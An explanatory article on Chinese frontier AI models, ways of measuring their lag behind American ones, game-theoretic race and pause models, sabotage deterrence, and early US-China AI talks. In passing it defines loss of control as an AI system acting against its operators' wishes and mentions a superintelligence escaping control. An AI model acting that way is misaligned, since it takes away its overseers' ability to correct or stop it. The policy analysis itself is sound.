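# Chinese frontier AI capability and US-China cooperation on AI security

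## The models, the governments and how a capability gap is measured

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems. US-China cooperation on AI security aims to manage dangers from these systems that neither country can guard against alone. It began with official talks in 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for communicating about AI incidents. Scholars, former officials and companies have proposed other channels.

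Chinese models improved a great deal over the same period. That could give the two governments more reason to coordinate or less, depending partly on whether one looks at how far Chinese models trail American ones or at what the Chinese models can do.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also building large models. China's field is wider. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American "frontier champions" against a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese developers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, picks out five of them:

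- DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 came close to the frontier despite American restrictions on chips
- Alibaba, the technology company behind the Qwen models
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models
- MiniMax, which has listed its shares in Hong Kong
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, a spin-off of Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models

The Chinese companies work with far less computing power, partly because of export controls, which require a government licence to supply certain chips, equipment or models abroad. Luong cites Bloomberg estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over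 ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

The two groups also release their models differently. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. Leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models, which customers can use only through services the developer controls.

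Luong attributes American companies' secrecy to cost. A company that has spent enormous sums on one training run, and whose edge lies in its data and training methods, has good reason to treat the model as a trade secret. Chinese developers cannot outspend their American rivals, and Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. Releasing weights for free wins users abroad and attracts outside developers who improve the models. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Beijing supports this approach because it wants to spread AI through the whole economy and depend less on foreign technology. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it because chips were scarce. The answer matters for forecasting because a developer that releases its weights out of necessity may stop once it no longer needs to.

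There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

The difference between closed and open-weight models matters for security because the developer of a closed model can still refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model after release. Publishing a model's weights gives up most of that control, and users can train the safeguards out of their own copies. Some of a closed model's abilities can still be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress came from distillation.

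### The governments and what they mean by AI security

AI security here means protection against serious harm from AI through misuse, accident, military use or loss of control. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot promptly stop.

In Washington, the White House sets AI policy and the State Department usually handles diplomacy. The Commerce Department administers the export controls, and its standards agency, NIST, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it was renamed and its emphasis narrowed to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and weaknesses or hidden behaviour in foreign models. "Security" in Washington therefore tends to mean national security, including security against China. CAISI's standing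 is also unsettled. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026) cites both the centre's published research on security vulnerabilities and a newspaper report that the White House had reined it in.

The Chinese government divides the work among more bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public, the industry and science ministries guide development, and the Foreign Ministry takes part in international talks. The nearest Chinese equivalent of CAISI, though not a close one, is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes that presented itself in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

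The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it to cover political stability. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Chinese standards bodies have also published a governance framework that lists misuse and loss of control among the risks of AI. The American and Chinese meanings of "AI security" therefore overlap only in part. An American official who proposes talks on the subject may have hackers and pathogens in mind, while a Chinese official takes the phrase to include censorship as well and, quite possibly, protection from American chip restrictions.

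The two countries also talk at different levels of authority. In official talks, or Track 1, participants speak for their governments and can commit them. The participants in unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, are scholars, former officials or company staff. They can raise ideas that serving officials could not be seen to raise, and they can keep meeting when relations are bad. But they cannot make commitments for their governments, such as a promise to answer a call about an AI system that is out of control.

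### Lag and level

Lag is the time between a capability first appearing in an American model and a Chinese model matching it. Level is what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

Chinese models can gain dangerous capabilities without any change in how far they lag behind American ones. Suppose American models score 150 on some scale of capability and gain 14 points a year, and Chinese models always reach the same score seven months later. Suppose also that a model scoring 164 can guide an amateur through an attack on a power company's network. American models reach that score after 12 months and Chinese models after 19. The lag is still seven months, but China now has models that can guide such an attack, and if they are open-weight, so does everybody else.

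If the leader crosses a capability threshold at time *t* and the follower trails by a constant lag *L*, the follower crosses it at *t* + *L*, whatever the size of *L*. A longer lag delays the crossing, but the follower stays below the threshold permanently only if progress stops.

Lag still matters to security because it gives defenders time to prepare. If American companies can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before an equally capable model is free to download, a seven-month lag helps them much more than a two-month one. The level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous may therefore shift as defenses improve, so treating it as fixed is a simplification. But a government that thinks mainly about lag sees a lead to protect and may suspect that talks would erode it, while one that thinks mainly about capability level sees a growing number of systems, under someone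 else's control, that could cause harm on its own territory.

### Putting models on one scale

Measuring a lag requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. A single test soon stops being useful for this because the best models score close to 100 percent on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams.

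Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each test, or benchmark, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score from 39 to 59 percent on the one with the shallow slope and from 25 to 72 percent on the steep one. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected.

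Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person needs to do the task.

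A model can score low on a general capability index and still be very good at a speciality such as hacking, which is why Epoch publishes a separate cyber index. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the general index overstates the capabilities of most Chinese models, because most of them are open-weight.

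### From points to months

The most common way to convert scores into a time gap is to take the best Chinese model, find the American model with the same score, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI did this for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

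Date-matching also requires a rule for when the lag starts, and the choice of rule can change the result by months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.2 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, within a point of GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives a lag of eight and a half months. Epoch instead counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. GPT-5 remained the best American model until 7 October, so this rule gives a lag of six and a half months. Date-matching also depends on public releases, and developers can have access to their models earlier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model about six weeks before the company announced it.

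Trend lines reduce the dependence on individual releases. One line is fitted to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, and the gap is the horizontal distance between them. For Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing it with the American models just below and just above it, and 6.1 months from trend lines. But trend lines smooth over sudden change, so a model that really does break with the past will look like an outlier until several more have followed. The choice of index can matter more than the choice of technique. On another index, weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind neighbouring American models.

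Trend lines can also measure how far behind Chinese models are in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now, and the forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level. If Chinese models trail by *D* points, the backward-looking gap is *D* divided by the American rate of progress and the forward-looking gap is *D* divided by the Chinese rate, so the two are equal only when both sides improve equally fast. On scaling01's trend lines, the backward-looking gap was about six months, while Chinese models would need 11 months from Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026 to match its estimated score. A government planning its defences needs the forward-looking gap, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

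### Why eight points can be four months or seven

One of Epoch AI's own results shows how much the measured gap depends on the method. Epoch found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones, and it put the lag at four months. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, since the strongest open-weight models in those months were Chinese.

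Epoch AI separately estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

The two figures use nearly the same scale. Both analyses fix it at the same two models, but Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in, and the trend analysis uses data from 1 September 2026, later than the open-closed study. In between, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0. Averaging the September scores over the same days gives a gap of about 9 points, which is close to eight months at 14 points a year. Correcting for the change of version therefore makes the disagreement between the two figures slightly larger and does not explain it.

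Much of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled data. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5 percent of those runs, which is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the estimated gap grew from four months to six.

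The remaining month or two probably comes less from statistics than from how each method converts the gap into time. Matching counts the lag from when a better model displaces the old leader, as in the GPT-5 case, which shortens it. Dividing by 14 assumes that the frontier advances evenly, but it moves in jumps and advanced quickly in spring 2026. Four months is a fair estimate of how long ago the best closed model was not clearly better, and seven months of how long the frontier takes, at its average pace, to cover the distance. The longer figure seems the better guide for a government asking how much warning it has. Epoch thinks its four months may be too low, because companies hold back some of their strongest closed models and open-weight models do worse on tests that are not public.

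This seven-month gap matches the long-run Chinese average only by coincidence. That average covers a different period and uses a different matching rule, which treats two models as equal if they score within a point of each other. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave a gap of only three months, at least partly because it could count Meta's open-weight Llama models, which are American.

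A given lag in months also represents a larger capability gap when the frontier advances faster. Before reasoning models, Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounted to 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag amounts to a little over 8 points. The difference in ability can therefore widen while the lag in months stays the same, even though the follower is improving more than twice as fast as before.

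### Votes and government tests

User preference ratings rank models by people's votes. On Arena, the best-known rating site, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied largely on such ratings. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. Votes show whether people like using a model, which benchmarks measure badly. But they cover only the questions people happen to ask, and voters cannot always judge the answers. Most can see that a web page looks good, but few can tell whether a proof is valid or an attack on a server would work. Kimi K3 came first for web design but, according to scaling01, trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics. Epoch leaves preference ratings out of its index because its formula needs scores from 0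 to 1.

Governments can test models on unpublished tasks, which developers cannot have trained them on. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier on a suite of benchmarks. But outsiders cannot check whether unpublished tasks are fair, and an American agency is not a neutral judge of America's lead, so Beijing has little reason to accept its results. CAISI's comparison also leaves out models that developers in either country have not publicly released.

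However, such tests can measure a model's level of capability directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out an attack. If a model took over the whole network, the result would be equally worrying however well American models performed.

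## What race models predict when the follower catches up

Theorists were modelling AI races more than a decade before Chinese developers came within months of the frontier. Some of their models predict that both sides become less careful about safety as the follower catches up, while others predict that an agreement becomes more valuable to both. The outcome depends largely on how much each government would mind the other winning and how bad it thinks an accident would be.

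### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone.

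A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The second team can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead. That wins it the race but makes a disaster more likely, and the trade is worthwhile only if the leader is being very careful. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to the point where overtaking starts to pay:

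leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. The unit of capability is what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the follower closes the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity then fell to 0.1, the leader could go back to complete safety without lengthening its lead.

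More competitors usually make the race more dangerous too. The chance of disaster rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five if no team knows its own or any other team's capability, enmity is 1, and capabilities vary by no more than a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

More surprisingly, giving the teams more information also raises the risk of disaster. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and let capabilities vary twice as widely as in the last example. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions when it is weak, but a weak team wins only against another weak one. Teams that know both capabilities cut precautions whenever the two are close, even if both teams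 are strong. At lower enmity, disaster can instead be more likely when each team knows only its own capability than when each knows both.

If all the teams dislike each other equally, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's safety. The second-best developer has usually been American too, so the model, taken literally, implies that a Chinese company seven months behind has no effect on the leader while another American company is closer. If enmities differ, however, the leader has to deter each rival separately, and a distant enemy can matter more than a near competitor. A rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 limits the leader's safety to 0.3, while a rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would limit it to 0.5.

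### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and on how decisive the race is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead))

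where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states stay careful. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

If decisiveness is infinite, Emery-Xu and colleagues' results for states that know each other's capabilities match those of Armstrong and colleagues. Both papers find that hostility reduces safety and that rivals who know they are close cut their precautions most. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous above a decisiveness of 6. Below that, it is safer on balance because states that discover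 they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

The paper illustrates this with two cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four. In the space race, by contrast, the two states were close, and the Soviet Union showed what it could do. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 pushed Washington to speed up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it holds generally.

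The AI race is fairly open by these standards, since anyone can test a released model and download an open-weight one. If small leads decide the race, then on this account openness is reassuring while the gap is wide and dangerous once it is narrow. It is unclear whether small leads do decide it. A single breakthrough that gave its owner lasting dominance would make the race very decisive, but a long run of releases, each matched within months, looks much less decisive.

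The effect of catching up may depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile follower holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. But a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of work by Stafford and co-authors, so catching up could then make the race safer.

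### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In these models each side chooses its precautions alone. Whether the two could agree to restrain themselves depends on which of two games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and races only if it expects the other to race.

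*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and it would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government. Even the winner may therefore do badly. The paper illustrates this with payoffs like these:

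| A state's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why *The Manhattan Trap* argues that even far-from-perfect checks on compliance could support an agreement.

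The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on valuing a lone victory at 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would cooperate, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The two descriptions therefore differ mostly over whether a lone victory is worth having. Officials will think it is if they expect to keep control of whatever their country builds and to be safe from attack while building it.

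*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example in which a government races even though it knows the danger. In the example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. As Chinese developers catch up, that chance presumably rises, which makes holding back without an agreement less attractive and increases the risk that an agreement could remove.

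Governments also worry about relative gains, meaning that a rival might benefit more from a deal than they do. This worry can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state subtracts 90 percent of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 (10 − 9), while racing against a rival that holds back is still worth 2, because the rival gets nothing and so there is nothing to subtract. Racing is also better if the rival races. With these payoffs, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when each state subtracts more than 80 percent.

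In practice, the leader fears that cooperation will help its rival catch up, and the follower fears that limits on the pace of AI development will stop it from catching up. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, instead propose a trade in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact is possible in their model only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A follower that has almost caught up may be harder to persuade with such an offer.

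### What a pause costs the leader

A leader that stops to test its models stays ahead only if its lead is longer than the pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a concrete length for one in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. For a simple calculation, treat this as a complete halt by the leader while the follower carries on at its usual pace:

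| Lead before the pause | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months (213 days) | 153 days ahead | 123 days ahead |
| Four months (122 days) | 62 days ahead | 32 days ahead |
| Two months (61 days) | 1 day ahead | 29 days behind |

A 90-day pause uses up 42 percent of a seven-month lead and 74 percent of a four-month lead. With a two-month lead, it puts the follower in front. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives the same limit for a fully hostile rival. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the leader can take precautions only until its lead runs out.

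If both sides pause for 90 days, the lead doesn't change. An agreement therefore saves the leader 90 days of its lead in every row, but those days matter more as the lead shrinks. A leader seven months ahead can pause alone for 90 days and stay ahead, but a leader two months ahead would lose its place unless the follower paused as well, which gives the follower something to bargain with.

Cheating on a joint pause also becomes more serious as the gap narrows. If the follower secretly kept working through a 90-day pause, a leader that began seven months ahead would still be four months ahead at the end. A leader that began two months ahead would be a month behind, perhaps without knowing it. So the closer the race, the sooner each side needs to be able to detect a breach.

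Breaches of a waiting period may be hard to detect. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that satellites and other national intelligence methods can easily observe the construction of the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. But a waiting period restricts what a company does with a model inside a data centre, which is much less visible from outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside companies with access much like an employee's, partly so that they can verify such commitments. If both countries did this, each would have to let inspectors its rival trusts see valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists whose work *The Manhattan Trap* draws on, argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance can reveal enough to threaten a state's security.

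The table simplifies the effect of Amodei's proposal in two ways. Companies could continue their research with models they already use, so each wait would slow them less than a full halt. But the rule would apply again to each significantly better model, and the delays would add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finds a total delay of 126 days before superintelligence, slightly more than a four-month lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's modelling to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both results depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast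 AI will speed up its own development.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, none of the leads in the table is nearly long enough, and the United States would probably need China's cooperation whether the gap is two months or seven.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could slow down alone without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, a leader that came out of its pause 29 days behind would catch up in about a month.

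That recovery seems optimistic. Chinese models have generally stayed within months of American ones, although a leader with such an advantage might be expected to pull away. One explanation is that followers learn a lot from the leader through distillation, published research or theft. Parrack warns that a rival could close much of the American lead overnight in this way. But if learning from the leader accounts for much of the follower's speed, a pause by the leader would also slow the follower, and the losses in the table would be overestimates.

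### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain each other without relying on a voluntary moratorium. They expect each state to guard its power relative to the others. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them too, so in either case its rivals have reason to stop the project. They could begin with covert operations that degrade a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from an open bid for dominance.

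Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. It argues that the choice is between unmanaged threats and threats that both sides have taken steps to stabilise.

Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. These objections apply more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which might need to disrupt only one project, but companies can defend against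 sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sees some promise in deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

The most serious difficulty is knowing when to act. Capability grows gradually, so there is no obvious point at which a rival's project becomes intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably. Analysts' estimates of the gap between publicly available models already differ by months, and an intelligence agency would be judging models that nobody outside the company had seen. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also criticises the plan,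 and Mazarr fears that such uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also rejects the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and make their own infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side control. If that is right, sabotage has no clear trigger, and race models with one enormous prize are less useful.

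### If the lag narrows, or only the level rises

The models give these predictions for a shorter lag and for a case in which both countries' models improve while the lag stays the same:

| Model | The lag narrows | Only the level rises |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, positions known | The leader cuts its precautions | No change, unless disasters become worse relative to losing |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, positions known | Both cut precautions, especially if small leads are decisive | More danger if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster |
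| Prisoner's dilemma | Both keep racing | Both keep racing, unless the payoffs change |
| Stag hunt | Holding back alone is riskier, and an agreement is worth more | Restraint is easier to agree on if winning alone becomes less attractive |
| Mutual sabotage | The follower has less reason to strike and the leader has more | Both have more reason to threaten sabotage |

The sabotage row is the least certain. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that China might not attack an American project if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race. But the race would then be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

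Most of these models deal with gaps between competitors, so a higher overall level of capability affects their predictions mainly by changing the payoffs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, relative to the difference between success and disaster. If more capable AI made disasters bad enough to double that difference, while losing stayed as bad as before, enmity would halve and the leader would double its precautions. A leader that is 0.25 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. The chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 50 percent, but the expected loss would still rise by a third because each disaster would be twice as bad. If losing also became twice as bad, the leader would take no extra precautions.

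Emery-Xu and colleagues add a reason why a more capable follower could make both sides less careful. Once the losing state's AI can cause a disaster too, each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger, however long its lead. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 55 percent of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's precautions mattered. This figure assumes that each would have chosen less than complete safety in that case.

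## 2022 to 2024: an assumed American lead and the first official talks

The race models' predictions depend on how large each government thinks the gap is. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in May 2024, prominent Americans still believed China was two or three years behind.

### Chip controls and early estimates of the gap

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the aim of US technology controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

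On 7 October the Commerce Department issued rules that required licences to supply China with advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories. The department would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making chips above set technical thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules mainly on military grounds, such as the use of chips in developing weapons of mass destruction, and also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Officials linked the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead at a briefing a week later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's client note *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

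Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, so relaxing any export control would work against his aim. If the aim had been to stay two generations ahead, the United States could have sold China older chips once it was three ahead.

Early estimates suggested that Chinese AI models were already well behind American ones. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) studied 26 large Chinese models. In an Asterisk interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They themselves put the gap at "years, not months". They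 also stressed China's dependence on the United States. They had found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones, and they expected Chinese progress to slow if foreign research did.

Some people in the American industry were more worried. Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, had called the American position "relatively precarious", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned the Senate that regulation could let China advance faster. Toner and colleagues, replying partly to them, argued that the United States was far enough ahead to regulate AI safely. Their reasoning resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. But it supports only American regulation and gives Washington no particular reason to seek rules in China.

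As late as May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, estimated the American lead at "two or three years, probably", and called that "an eternity", Analytics India Magazine reported.

These estimates were too high. On Epoch AI's index the gap peaked at 14 months, in the same month that Schmidt spoke. Toner and colleagues may have meant how long China would need to catch up, rather than how far behind it was, but that forecast was also too long. GPT-4 was the best American model when their article appeared, and a Chinese model passed it on Epoch's index 11 months later.

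Schmidt later admitted his mistake in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, saying "I'm now wrong" and naming Alibaba's Qwen among the Chinese models that had caught up or come very close. In November 2024, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported his view that China seemed to have found enough chips, and that even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

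While American officials believed they were years ahead, they had little reason to offer China anything in exchange for restraint. A 90-day pause would have used up only about 12 percent of a two-year lead, so the United States could have stopped alone and kept most of its lead. Chinese models also seemed too weak to be a serious danger in themselves. In return for restraint, China wanted chips, which Washington believed were the main thing keeping the United States ahead.

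### Bletchley and Woodside

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). The signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but the declaration was not a treaty and set no limits on models. China also launched its Global AI Governance Initiative that autumn. Chinese and American scholars had already been meeting unofficially, and one series of talks, run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024).

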